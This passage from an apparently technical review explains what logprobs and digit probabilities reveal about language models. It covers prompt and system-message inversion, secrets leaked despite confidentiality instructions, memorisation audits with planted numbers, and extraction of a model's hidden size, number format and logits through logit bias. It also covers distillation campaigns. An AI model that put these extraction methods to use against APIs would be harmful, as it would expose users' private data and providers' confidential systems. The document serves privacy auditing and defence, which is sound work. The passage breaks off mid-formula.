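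The method recovered 27% of unfamiliar prompts exactly, and 23% when used on the chat version of the model. The rest were often close but wrong in the details. In one example, the reconstruction kept the structure of the question but replaced John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men*, published in 1937, with J.D. Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye*, published in 1951. A reconstruction can therefore look convincing even when it gets a private number wrong.

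Morris and colleagues also needed nearly all of the probabilities to recover the input exactly. When they kept only those of the most likely tokens, reconstruction was poor. The probabilities of the top 20 tokens or the ten digits would not be enough for this method.

In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025), Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues improved inversion by reducing the number of logprobs needed at each step and by using the probabilities from many steps of the model's answer instead of only the first.

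The first improvement uses the fact that the logit of each token $i$ is the product of the hidden state $h$ with a vector $w_i$. Subtracting the logprob of a reference token $r$ removes the softmax's shared constant:

$$\ln p_i - \ln p_r = (w_i - w_r) \cdot h$$

Each difference is one linear equation in the coordinates of $h$. If $h$ has $D$ coordinates, $D$ suitable differences contain all the information in the full list of logprobs. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, which has a vocabulary of 100,277 tokens, Nazir and colleagues estimate that around 4,600 logprobs are needed per step.

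Ten digits give only nine such equations, which can't determine thousands of unknown coordinates. The digits' probabilities can still reveal a particular fact about the prompt if that fact shifts the hidden state in a way that makes some digits more likely relative to others.

The second improvement helps because an answer often repeats or paraphrases parts of its prompt. In one example, the hidden word "afraid" could be recovered only after the model wrote "fear". The table compares how often three methods recovered the exact prompt from Llama 2 Chat.

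| Hidden prompts | One step of probabilities | Written text only | Up to 64 steps of probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training prompts | 23% | 21% | 51% |
| Requests for code | 8% | 17% | 60% |
| Conversations with an assistant | 7% | 1% | 13% |

The first column gives results for a version of Morris and colleagues' method, and the last column gives results for the new method. The success rates depended heavily on the conditions. Nazir and colleagues trained on two million prompts and the target model's responses to them, and needed thousands of logprobs at every step. Exact recovery fell to 33%, 22% and 5% on the three sets when the target was the newer Llama 3 Instruct and they used up to 32 steps.

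System messages, the hidden instructions that companies most want to protect, were even harder to reconstruct. The reconstructions scored 34 to 38 out of 100 for word overlap with the originals, and 44 to 51 after extra training on 50 examples. The method also worked poorly on models it had not trained on. On Mistral 7B, one such model, it scored 38 for word overlap, while the method that used only text scored 61.

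Later work has continued to develop methods for reconstructing hidden inputs from output text alone. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) assumes that the attacker has the model's weights and sees its written output. *PTP* (2026) removes the need for weights by training a reverse model on text generated by the target model. Withholding logprobs makes reconstruction harder in some settings but doesn't rule it out.

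All of these studies used general tokens, and their success rates do not apply to digits. One distribution over digits is very unlikely to reveal a whole prompt. It is more likely to reveal a fact with only a few possible values, such as whether the prompt contains an earlier score.

### Secret numbers in ordinary text

*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on digits. The researchers put a random number in the context of eight commercial models and told them never to reveal it. The models refused every direct request for the number. The researchers then gave them harmless, unrelated tasks and trained decoders to guess the number from the responses, without using logprobs.

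From Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the decoders recovered every two-digit secret in the test. They recovered the whole of a four-digit secret 82% of the time from Opus and 44% of the time from Gemini, while a random guess would be right one time in 10,000. Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano revealed nothing measurable about four-digit secrets. These are best-case results, since the researchers report the most revealing task and the best decoder for each model. Also, because only 100 two-digit numbers exist, the decoders had almost certainly seen each of them during training.

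Fairoze and colleagues suggest that models leak a secret by avoiding it. For example, a model told to protect the number 7 can reveal it by writing every digit except 7 when asked for random digits. Across the eight models, those that avoided the secret more also leaked it more, with a rank correlation of 0.95. Detailed confidentiality instructions increased the leakage. With a brief instruction, the decoders correctly guessed 5% of Opus's secret digits, which is below chance, but with a long policy they correctly guessed 64%.

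This kind of leak could be easier to see in digit probabilities. An observer of text needs many responses to notice that a digit is missing, while an unusually low logprob could reveal it in one. Fairoze and colleagues note that their results are a lower limit on what someone with more access could extract. They also assumed that the observer knew the secret's length and that the instructions named the value to protect.

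### An audit of digit leakage

None of these studies measured what the probabilities of the ten digits reveal on their own. An auditor can measure this with invented inputs, which expose no real secrets and have known correct answers. Suppose a clinic's software puts a patient's record in the prompt and then asks the model to rate the clarity of an unrelated letter from 0 to 9. The auditor writes fictional records that are identical except for the diagnosis, chosen from eight, and tests whether the digit probabilities reveal it.

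Every diagnosis should appear with every letter. Otherwise, a classifier might learn that one diagnosis happened to come with clearer letters. The names of the diagnoses should have the same number of tokens, so that the length of the prompt doesn't give them away. The auditor also needs several wordings of the question. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (Huang and Liu, 2026) warns that even the fixed words before an answer can change the probabilities of the numbers a model chooses.

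If ratings can have two digits, the auditor should record the probabilities at both digit positions. Huang and Liu changed the activity of a single neuron just before Qwen3-4B chose a number from 1 to 30. The model's answer changed from 17 to 15, so only the second digit differed.

The auditor sends the requests in random order, so that a change in the API during the test can't look like an effect of the diagnosis, and repeats each request ten times to compare a single answer with an average. If a digit is missing from the returned list, the auditor can fill in the lowest visible logprob, as Chauvin and colleagues did. The auditor then trains the same type of classifier on five versions of the data.

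| Data for the classifier | What it measures |
|---|---|
| The written digit | Leakage through the text alone |
| The expected rating | Leakage through the average |
| The digit distribution | Leakage through all ten digits |
| The ten logprobs before rescaling | The same, plus the total probability of all other tokens |
| The full top-20 list | Leakage when the API also returns other tokens |

The gap between the first and third rows shows how much the digit probabilities add to the answer. The classifiers need to work on letters and wordings outside their training data, because a real observer would face new ones.

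Accuracy is easy to understand, but it ignores how confident the classifier was. A second measure estimates the leakage in bits:

$$\text{leakage} \approx \log_2 K + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 q_i$$

Here $K$ is the number of equally common secrets, $n$ is the number of test answers, and $q_i$ is the probability that the classifier gave the correct secret for answer $i$. With eight diagnoses, $\log_2 K$ is 3. If the average of $\log_2 q_i$ is −2.6, each answer reveals about 0.4 bits. This estimate is conservative because a better classifier might extract more. In Fairoze and colleagues' experiment, decoders for Opus got every two-digit secret right, but the same kind of calculation gave only 4.6 of the possible 6.6 bits because the decoders were not fully confident. An audit should therefore report both accuracy and estimated bits.

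A second test can show directly that the probabilities reveal more than any written digit could. The auditor replaces the diagnosis with one of 100 equally common record numbers. A written digit has only ten possible values, so a classifier that sees only the digit can identify at most 10% of the record numbers. If a classifier that sees the digit distribution is reliably more than 10% accurate, the extra information must come from the probabilities.

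Two controls show whether the audit works. In some prompts, the auditor replaces the diagnosis with something that should affect the rating, such as an earlier score for the letter. If the classifier can't detect that, its failure to detect a diagnosis means little. The auditor also shuffles the diagnoses among the training examples and repeats the training many times. Accuracy should then fall to about one in eight, and any higher result points to a mistake in the design.

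The image study suggests planning for at least 5,000 training queries, since 100 were enough to beat chance but not to show the full leakage. With 1,000 independent test answers, an accuracy of 12.5% has a standard error of about one percentage point. The auditor should estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole letters, as with whole conversations in the self-rating tests.

The last thing to vary is the number of answers the observer sees. If each answer leaked 0.4 bits of new information, eight answers about the same patient could provide the three bits needed to identify the diagnosis. In practice, the answers will partly repeat one another. Testing the classifiers on one, five and twenty answers per record shows how quickly the leakage grows, which matters for any service that lets a user ask many questions about the same hidden text.

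## Measuring whether a model has memorised private numbers

A model can also reveal numbers that appear nowhere in its prompt, because it memorised them during training. Companies often fine-tune models on emails, customer records or medical notes, which contain phone, account and identity numbers. A company can use digit probabilities to test for such memorisation before releasing a model.

Numbers suit this test better than most text. When a model completes a sentence correctly, it's hard to tell whether it memorised the sentence or made a good guess, because nobody can list every other plausible ending. With nine-digit numbers, all the alternatives can be listed, since there are exactly one billion possible strings. If someone picks one at random, a model that has never seen it has no basis for assigning it a higher probability than the others.

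### Planting test numbers

*The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2019) turned this idea into a test that researchers still use. The auditor invents the numbers, so the test exposes nobody's data.

1. Write a sentence with a gap for a number, and make several test records by filling the gap with random digits.
2. Add some records to the training data once and others many times. Keep other random numbers out of the data as controls.
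3. Train the model in the same way as the version meant for release.
4. Give the trained model the sentence and compute the probability of each planted number with the chain rule.
5. Rank each planted number among all the numbers that could have filled the gap, starting with the most likely.

The result is the number's exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 N - \log_2 r$$

Here $N$ is the number of candidates and $r$ is the planted number's rank. Ranking first gives an exposure of 29.9 bits among a billion candidates and 13.3 bits among the 10,000 four-digit codes. Ranking last gives 0. Each time the rank halves, exposure rises by one bit. A number that the model has not memorised is equally likely to have any rank, so its exposure has a 50% chance of being above 1 and only about a 0.1% chance of being above 10.

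In one experiment, Carlini and colleagues planted a nine-digit number in a small collection of financial news. After training, the model gave that number the highest probability of all billion candidates, about 15 times that of the runner-up, which differed by one digit. But greedy decoding would not have produced it, because the most likely first digit was 0 and the planted number began with 2. A number with high exposure is therefore more likely than the alternatives under the model, but it may not appear in ordinary output.

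Scoring a billion candidates takes a lot of computing, so an auditor can score a random sample of them as controls instead. If a share $f$ of the controls are at least as likely as the planted number, its exposure is about $-\log_2 f$. With 20 such controls out of 1,000, that is 5.6 bits. If no control is as likely, the auditor can conclude only that the exposure is probably around 10 bits or more. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (2026) used 256 controls, enough to measure up to about 8 bits by counting. Carlini and colleagues estimated higher values by fitting a curve to the control scores, which works only if the curve still holds far beyond the sampled scores.

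### How the test design changes the result

Exposure depends on more than the number of copies in the training data. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) planted four-digit codes in the training data of several models and ranked each code against all 10,000 possibilities. Commas between the digits made each digit a separate token. The table shows results for GPT-OSS-20B, fine-tuned to classify questions from bank customers.

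| Comparison | Copies of each code | Median exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Early or late in training, constant learning rate | 8 | 3.68 or 13.29 |
| Early or late in training, falling learning rate | 8 | 8.76 or 1.32 |
| Without or with other codes planted more often | 4 | 3.36 or 13.29 |
| Code visible in the input or removed from it | 64 or 16 | Below 1.2 or 13.29 |

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the model's weights. If it stays constant, the model has less time to forget numbers that appear late in training, but if it falls towards zero, those numbers hardly change the weights. An auditor who plants all the numbers at one point in training could therefore measure very high or very low memorisation, depending on the learning rate schedule.

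The last row matters most for real data. In both cases, the model had to write the code in its answer. When the input also contained the code, the model learned to copy it, and it copied a different code when the researchers swapped one in. When the input left the code out, the model could only produce it by linking it to the rest of the record, such as the customer's name, so it memorised the code.

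Test numbers should therefore appear in training in the same way as the real ones. Schwarzschild and colleagues recommend testing the trained model with the number visible in the prompt, hidden, and replaced by another. If the model gives the right number only when the prompt contains it, the test shows copying from the prompt, not memorisation.

### Telling memorisation from a good guess

Real private numbers are easier to guess than random ones. A US phone number, for example, starts with an area code, which a model can often infer from a city or address earlier in the text. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, gave Pythia 6.9B, an open research model, the text that came before phone numbers in its training data. The model produced the correct area code for 19.7% of the numbers, but the full phone number for only 3.3%. These percentages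 match 12 and 2 numbers out of 61, so they are imprecise, and without a comparison group we can't tell how many of the area codes were guessed rather than memorised.

Check digits cause a similar problem. Many card and identity numbers include a digit calculated from the others to catch typing errors, so only one string in ten may be valid. If a model has learned the rule, it may rank all valid numbers above all invalid ones. Valid numbers it has never seen would then have a median exposure of 4.3 bits instead of 1, because ranking in the top tenth adds $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits.

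The remedy is to give the controls the same structure as the planted number. The controls for a phone number should share its area code, for example, and should have correct check digits if the planted number does. Any advantage from the structure then applies equally to the planted number and the controls. This also lowers the maximum exposure. A ten-digit phone number with a known area code has at most 10 million possible endings, so its exposure can't exceed 23.3 bits.

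*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) turned this comparison into a test with a chosen false-alarm rate. With 999 matched controls and a rate of 1%, a number counts as memorised only if it is more probable than the tenth most likely control. Testing 1,000 numbers that the model never saw would produce about ten false alarms. A number that fails the test may still be memorised, since a different prompt could lead the model to produce it.

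A test in which OLMo 2 32B completed Wikipedia passages shows why controls matter. With ten-token endings, the model exactly reproduced the endings of 7.5% of passages from its training data. It also did so for 1.8% of passages from after its training cutoff, and memorisation can't explain those matches. With 50-token endings, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. Random digits are much harder to guess than prose, but a phone number is no longer than the ten-token endings, so its predictable parts can distort the result of a memorisation test.

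### Why hiding logprobs does not prevent leaks

Suppose a model gives each digit of a memorised ten-digit number a probability of 0.4, given the digits before it. The probability of the whole number is $0.4^{10}$, or about 0.0001. If some other digit is more likely at even one position, greedy decoding will never produce the number. But someone who samples many answers has a good chance of seeing it. With a probability $p$ per attempt, the chance that it appears at least once in $n$ independent attempts is

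$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

For $p = 0.0001$, this is 10% after 1,000 attempts, 63% after 10,000 and 95% after about 30,000. None of these attempts requires logprobs.

*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) uses this formula to argue that a single greedy test understates the risk. In one example, a model had a 16.2% chance of reproducing a training passage when it sampled, but greedy decoding missed the passage because one correct token was only the second most likely.

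The 10,000 samples would also contain thousands of wrong numbers, so they would help only someone who can tell which one is right. But Hayes and colleagues point out that people can often check phone and card numbers by other means. They suggest limiting how many queries a user can make, so that anyone trying to extract a number is unlikely to get enough attempts.

A model can also memorise a number without putting it at practical risk of extraction. Cooper and colleagues call a text "extractably memorized" only if it passes the comparison with controls and is nearly certain to appear within a realistic number of attempts, such as 100,000. A nine-digit number with a probability of one in 10 million is 100 times as likely as chance and could rank first among the billion possible numbers. An attacker would still need about 30 million samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

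### What researchers have measured

In an influential early study, *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-2, a tiny model by current standards, on European court cases, company emails and reviews of healthcare providers. They generated about four million tokens from each fine-tuned model and looked for personal details from the training data, leaving out any that the original GPT-2 also produced.

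On the court cases, GPT-2 Large revealed 23% of the personal details. Only 30% of the details it generated were in the training data, so an outsider could not have been sure that any single one was real. The model's probabilities revealed more than its generated text. When the researchers removed a detail from a training sentence and offered 100 candidates, the probabilities identified the right one 70% of the time, compared with 1% for guessing. Details that appeared twice as often in the training data leaked about twice as often.

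Noor, Lyu and Jiang measured how repetition affects memorisation in newer small models in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026). They planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each between 1 and 50 times, then gave the models the text that came before each one. The table shows how often greedy decoding produced the right address or number after ordinary fine-tuning.

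| Copies | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 3 1B | VaultGemma 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 16.4% | 46.9% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 64.4% | 88.1% | 1.1% | 0% |
| 20 | 94.7% | 94.0% | 7.7% | 6.3% |
| 50 | 100% | 100% | 61.7% | 45.8% |

The number of copies a model can be trained on without reproducing a value depends on the training settings, so a developer can't take a safe number from someone else's experiment. A few copies appear harmless for some models in the table, but those results are for only one set of settings. When Noor and colleagues instead chose the settings that gave each model its best task performance, Gemma 3 reproduced 30% of the values that appeared in a single record, though this varied widely between runs. VaultGemma's rate for ten copies rose from 0% to 96%.

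*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found, by contrast, that frequency predicted memorisation poorly. Its personal data appeared only in the training inputs, whereas Noor and colleagues trained the models to write the missing value. Schwarzschild and colleagues' results suggest that this difference matters a great deal, although the two studies also used different data and models.

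Exposure only moderately predicted which planted values a model would reproduce, with an AUROC of 0.69 across the models that Noor and colleagues trained without added noise. An audit should therefore report both exposure, which can detect weak memorisation, and the share of numbers that the model reproduces.

### Protecting numbers during training

Removing duplicates is the simplest protection. In the table, going from ten copies to one would have cut Llama's rate from 64% to zero. But deleting identical documents is not enough if the same phone number appears in 50 different emails, so the developer also has to look for repeated numbers and decide which ones, such as public helplines, the model should know. Even then, a model can memorise a number from a single copy, as Gemma 3's results show.

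Deleting private numbers altogether would be safer if software could find them reliably. Subramani and colleagues ran an improved detector on the Pile, a large public training dataset. It flagged about 1.28 million phone numbers without a country code, but they estimate that only 278,000 were real. Deleting everything it flagged would therefore remove about a million harmless numbers. They did not measure how many real phone numbers it missed. Lukas and colleagues cite a tool for clinical notes that found 97% of names but only 80% of care unit numbers.

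In the researchers' own tests, removing personal details before training reduced the measured leakage to zero. But they used the same software to remove the details and to look for leaks, so they could not detect anything it had missed. The model's perplexity on new text also rose from 9 to 16. Much of this increase may come from the missing details, since the unprotected model had a perplexity of 14 when the researchers masked the personal details it generated.

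Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the trained model. The usual method caps the effect of each training example on the weights and then adds random noise. For any outcome, such as a certain number appearing in the model's answers, it guarantees that

$$P(\text{with the record}) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(\text{without the record}) + \delta$$

Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ give more protection. If a random nine-digit number appears in one record and the model wasn't trained on that record, the chance that 10,000 samples include the number is at most 0.001%. With $\varepsilon = 5$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, the values Noor and colleagues used, training on the record can raise that chance to at most 0.15%. If two records contain the number, the limit is about 22%. With three, the limit exceeds 100%, so there is no guarantee. Differential privacy therefore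 works best after the developer has removed duplicates.

The protection can be much stronger in practice than the guarantee. With these settings, Noor and colleagues' four models reproduced none of the planted values in 9,600 tests, including those with 50 copies. Carlini and colleagues found that even a tiny amount of noise, with an $\varepsilon$ of one billion, reduced the exposure of a planted number from 31.0 to 2.8 bits. Neither result rules out a better attack. In Lukas and colleagues' tests with $\varepsilon = 8$, GPT-2 Large still revealed about 3% of the personal details in the court cases, and using its probabilities to choose among 100 candidates gave the right one 8% of the time.

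Noise also makes models less capable. Noor and colleagues tested whether their models could tell if one sentence follows from another, a task with three possible answers. Llama's accuracy fell from 79% to 47% and Gemma 2's from 87% to 74%. Choosing settings for each model limited Gemma 2's loss to 8 points but left Llama at 47%. Capping the effect of each example without adding noise maintained or improved accuracy, to within a small margin, but did not reliably protect the numbers. It reduced Llama's rate for ten copies from 64% to 2%, but Llama still reproduced every value with 50 copies. Gemma 3's rate for 50 copies rose from 62% to 83%.

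Protecting the data used in one stage of training does not protect the data added in the next. Google trained VaultGemma from the start with differential privacy, and *VaultGemma* (2025) reports no detectable memorisation of that initial training data, although the model is less capable than models trained without differential privacy. When Noor and colleagues fine-tuned VaultGemma without differential privacy, it reproduced nearly half of the values they had planted 50 times in the fine-tuning data. A company that fine-tunes such a model on its own records therefore has to protect those records itself and run its own test with planted numbers.

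## What the probabilities reveal about the model behind an API

Companies often keep a model's size, number format and updates secret. Logprobs can reveal some of these details, and a competitor can use logprobs to train a copy of the model. Customers can also use them to check whether a provider is still serving the model it advertises.

### The size of the hidden state

A model computes all its logits from the hidden state, which has far fewer coordinates than the vocabulary has tokens. Suppose a toy model has a hidden state with a single coordinate, $h$, and a vocabulary of three tokens. It multiplies $h$ by 2, 1 and −1 to get the logits of A, B and C, respectively. The table shows its output for three prompts.

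| $h$ | Logits of A, B, C | Probabilities | $\ln p_A - \ln p_B$ | $\ln p_A - \ln p_C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0, 0.5, −0.5 | 0.547, 0.331, 0.122 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2, 1, −1 | 0.705, 0.259, 0.035 | 1 | 3 |
| −1 | −2, −1, 1 | 0.042, 0.114, 0.844 | −1 | −3 |

The last column is always three times the one before it, even though the probabilities look unrelated. On a graph of one difference against the other, every output would fall on the same straight line. If the hidden state had two coordinates, the outputs could fall anywhere on the graph. Someone who sees only the logprobs can therefore tell that the hidden state has one coordinate.

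The same reasoning works for a real model. Write $W$ for the matrix that turns hidden states into logits, $H$ for a table with one hidden state per prompt, and $Z$ for the table of the resulting logits. If the hidden state has $D$ coordinates, then

$$Z = WH, \qquad \text{rank}(Z) \le D$$

The rank is the largest number of outputs we can pick so that none is a weighted sum of the others. It rises by one with each new prompt, up to a limit of $D$. Rounding obscures this limit, so researchers look for a sharp drop in the singular values, which measure how far the outputs spread in each independent direction.

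*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on six open models and found the hidden size to within one for five of them. For GPT-2 Small, the method gave 757 instead of 768 because that model effectively uses only 757 directions.

Carlini and colleagues then applied the method to five OpenAI models, with the company's permission. The API returned only a few logprobs at a time, but it offered logit bias, a setting that adds a chosen amount to a token's logit. By using it to raise other tokens into the returned list, they could assemble complete outputs over many requests. OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were correct. They published three, each of which cost one or two dollars to find: 1,024 for ada, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002. At OpenAI's request, they withheld the sizes of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

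Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) discovered the method independently in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They collected nearly 6,000 outputs from GPT-3.5 Turbo and saw the singular values drop between the 4,600th and 4,650th, which gives an upper limit of about 4,650 coordinates. They guessed that the true number was 4,096, the figure often quoted, because developers traditionally choose powers of two and about 500 corrupted outputs would explain the excess. Most known models with 4,096 coordinates have around 7 billion parameters, so they thought GPT-3.5 Turbo probably used a similar number of parameters for each token.

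The hidden size alone is of little use to a competitor. Carlini and colleagues also recovered the whole matrix $W$ for ada and babbage, apart from an unknown change of coordinates. They saw no immediate practical consequences and no obvious way to extend the attack to deeper layers.

More usefully, Finlayson and colleagues pointed out that once an observer knows which outputs are possible, part of an output determines the rest. In the toy model, if the first difference is 0.8, the second must be 2.4. They estimated that this would reduce the number of requests needed to get a complete output from at least 20,000 to about 800, so reconstructing prompts would also take fewer requests. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response to Carlini and colleagues' work, so these figures apply only to the APIs of early 2024.

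The probabilities of the ten digits can't reveal the hidden size, because the rank of their nine differences is at most nine, whether the hidden state has 1,000 coordinates or 10,000. Carlini and colleagues note that a subset of the vocabulary reveals the hidden size only if it contains more tokens than the hidden state has coordinates.

### The number format of the logits

Computers store numbers with limited precision. The FP32 format uses 32 bits per number, BF16 uses 16 and FP8 uses 8. Formats with fewer bits save memory and computing time, but they can represent fewer values. For example, BF16 can store only multiples of 0.0625 between 8 and 16.

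Suppose a very coarse number format can store only multiples of 0.25, and a model with three tokens has logits of 3.25, 2.50 and 1.00. The softmax subtracts the same constant, 3.706, from all of them, so the logprobs are −0.456, −1.206 and −2.706. None of these is a multiple of 0.25, but adding 3.706 to each restores the logits. If the logits had been arbitrary numbers, almost certainly no single shift would turn all three logprobs into multiples of 0.25.

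Zhang, Rando and colleagues turned this into a test in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*. For each format, starting with the coarsest, they searched for a shift that would turn all 20 logprobs from one API response into values the format can store. If no format fitted, the test returned FP32.

Zhang and colleagues ran the test on 100 prompts per model. It classified GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash as FP32 every time, and GPT-4.1 as BF16 every time. It classified GPT-4o as BF16 on 97 prompts and as FP8 on the other three. They attribute such disagreements to large logits, where BF16 values are so widely spaced that they can look like FP8.

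The test also made mistakes on logits whose format was known. When logits had been converted to one type of FP8, it reported another type 11% of the time, because a different shift happened to make them fit that type too. An FP32 result is weaker evidence than a BF16 result, since any high-precision calculation on the logits before the softmax would hide a coarser format. The results also apply only to the logits, and a model can store its weights in a different format.

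Ten digit logprobs would probably be enough to distinguish BF16 from FP32, although Zhang and colleagues used 20. One logprob narrows the search to at most 65,536 shifts, the number of values that 16 bits can represent, and the other nine test each shift. An arbitrary number between 8 and 16 has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of falling within 0.00001 of a BF16 value, the margin they allowed for rounding. All nine are extremely unlikely to do so by chance, even after trying every shift. The two FP8 formats would be harder to distinguish with ten logprobs than with 20.

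### Rounding can reveal logits without logprobs

Logprobs show how far apart the logits are but not their absolute level. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, found that if the API offers logit bias, rounding can reveal that level from the output tokens alone.

Imagine a computer that keeps three significant digits, so it stores numbers below 100 to one decimal place and numbers from 100 to 999 as whole numbers. Two models have different logits for tokens A and B but the same probabilities, because A's logit is 1.0 higher than B's in both. A user adds 2.0 to A's logit and 3.4 to B's.

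| | Original logits | Exact sums | Rounded sums | Token written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 98.0, 97.0 | 100.0, 100.4 | 100, 100 | A, if ties go to A |
| Second model | 90.0, 89.0 | 92.0, 92.4 | 92.0, 92.4 | B |

Both models would write B without rounding, but when the logits are rounded, the written token shows which model has the higher logits. Binary formats have the same weakness because the gap between neighbouring values doubles at every power of two.

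Chen and Gong proved that the method reveals two logits exactly in at most 52 requests when five conditions hold. The model must always write the token with the highest score, its logits must stay exactly the same between requests, and it must break ties by a fixed rule. The server must add the bias in FP32 with one rounding step, and the observer must know the approximate range of the logits.

The method was tested 704 times on 11 open models with 14 million to 4 billion parameters. It recovered the logits exactly in all 504 tests where they fell within the assumed range. In the other 200, it gave a wrong answer 103 times and no answer 97 times. A version that searched more than one range was right for all 128 prompts on each of vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp, three widely used programs for running models. It needed about 119 requests per prompt on average.

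Chen and Gong ran all the servers themselves and did not test a commercial API. The logits vary slightly with the number of requests a server handles together. When Chen and Gong changed that number from one to four, 15 of 16 recovered pairs of logits changed. The method still worked at each fixed number, but a commercial server may not keep that number fixed.

The absolute level of the logits can complete a reconstruction of the matrix $W$. Chen and Gong recovered the whole matrix, again up to a change of coordinates, for a model with only 260,000 parameters. This took 96 prompts and about 1.4 million token choices. About 98% of those choices were used to measure the differences between logits, which earlier methods could already do. The rounding leak therefore adds a little to what logit bias already reveals, and a provider can close it by subtracting the largest logit before adding the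 bias.

### Copying a model by distillation

Developers can acquire a model's abilities without its weights through distillation, in which they train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes distillation as a legitimate method that AI companies routinely use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Most companies object when competitors distill their models without permission.

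Suppose a teacher gives an essay a 7 with probability 0.6, an 8 with 0.3 and a 6 with 0.1. If the student sees only a written 7, the standard loss treats 8, 6 and 1 as equally wrong. If the student also sees the probabilities, its developers can use the loss

$$-\sum_{d=0}^{9} q_d \ln p_d$$

where $q_d$ is the teacher's probability for digit $d$ and $p_d$ is the student's. This loss is lowest when the two distributions match. A single answer then teaches the student that 8 is three times as likely as 6, and that 1 is not a serious option.

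A developer can also estimate these probabilities from written digits alone, but would need around 200 sampled answers to estimate the 0.3 to within about three percentage points. With logprobs, one answer is enough. In practice, logprobs reduce the number of answers needed by less than 200-fold, because a student model also learns from the ratings of similar essays, and the errors in individual samples partly cancel out.

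The logprobs of the ten digits could therefore help a competitor copy a model that grades essays, since those digits make up its whole output. They would be much less useful for copying the ability to write software or prove theorems, because that would require long answers and the probabilities of many other tokens. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that the risk of distillation may be one reason most APIs do not return probabilities for the full vocabulary.

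In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models by using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges. According to the Taiwanese news report *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (台灣產經新聞網, 2026), Anthropic told two US senators that people linked to Alibaba had generated another 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5.

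The US government has made similar accusations. The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies and estimates that they extracted billions of tokens from American models.

Researchers and officials disagree about how much the Chinese companies depend on distillation. The three agencies call it the core of the companies' development strategy. Toner (2026), in written testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, also sees strong evidence that Chinese companies use distillation, but describes it as far from the only factor. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, argues that policymakers should find out how much it contributes to the threat before they restrict AI models further. The number of exchanges can't resolve this disagreement, because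 it doesn't show how much worse the student models would have been without them.

The most valuable material in these campaigns seems to have been text. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* quotes the company as saying that the best data for distillation are transcripts of Claude's reasoning. Withholding logprobs would make a model's exact probabilities more expensive to copy, but it would not stop anyone from collecting such transcripts. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports that new safeguards, aimed largely at protecting that reasoning, cut the amount of harvested data by about 90% to 99%.

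### Identifying the model behind an API

The patterns that reveal a model's hidden size can also identify the model. In the toy model, the second difference was always three times the first. In a model with multipliers of 2, 0 and −1, it would be 1.5 times the first. An observer who sees differences of 1 and 3 can therefore tell, without knowing the prompt, that the output could have come from the first model but not the second.

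Finlayson and colleagues tested this on Pythia 70M, a small open model whose developers published many versions saved during training. An output matched the pattern of the version that produced it, but not those of the versions saved just before and after. An auditor could use the same test to check whether a company is secretly selling access to an open model whose licence forbids commercial use. A match would be strong evidence of this, but a mismatch would not rule it out, because a little extra training changes the pattern.

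The pattern can also help narrow down what a provider has changed. If the logits change but the pattern stays the same, the matrix $W$ is probably unchanged, and the provider may have edited a hidden prompt or retrained only parts of the model other than $W$. If the pattern changes as well, the provider has probably retrained or replaced the whole model.

This test needs more tokens than the hidden state has coordinates, so it doesn't work with ten digits. A hidden state with thousands of coordinates can produce nearly any combination of the nine differences between the digits' logprobs. An auditor who sees only these logprobs can instead send identical prompts to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, then compare the logprobs. The auditor needs such a copy, which is possible with open models, and has to allow for small differences in the logprobs that different computers produce.

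### Detecting silent changes

Checking whether a model has changed is easier than identifying it, because the auditor only has to compare the API's output with its earlier output. If a provider updates a model halfway through a study that computes ratings from digit probabilities, the average rating may rise even though the texts are no better. Chauvin and colleagues, who tracked GPT-4.1's logprobs for two weeks, developed a simple test to detect such changes.

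The auditor sends the same short prompt several times before and after a possible change, averages the logprob of each token, and compares the averages. For the ten digits, the average difference is

$$S = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{d=0}^{9}\left|\,\bar a_d^{\text{before}} - \bar a_d^{\text{after}}\right|$$

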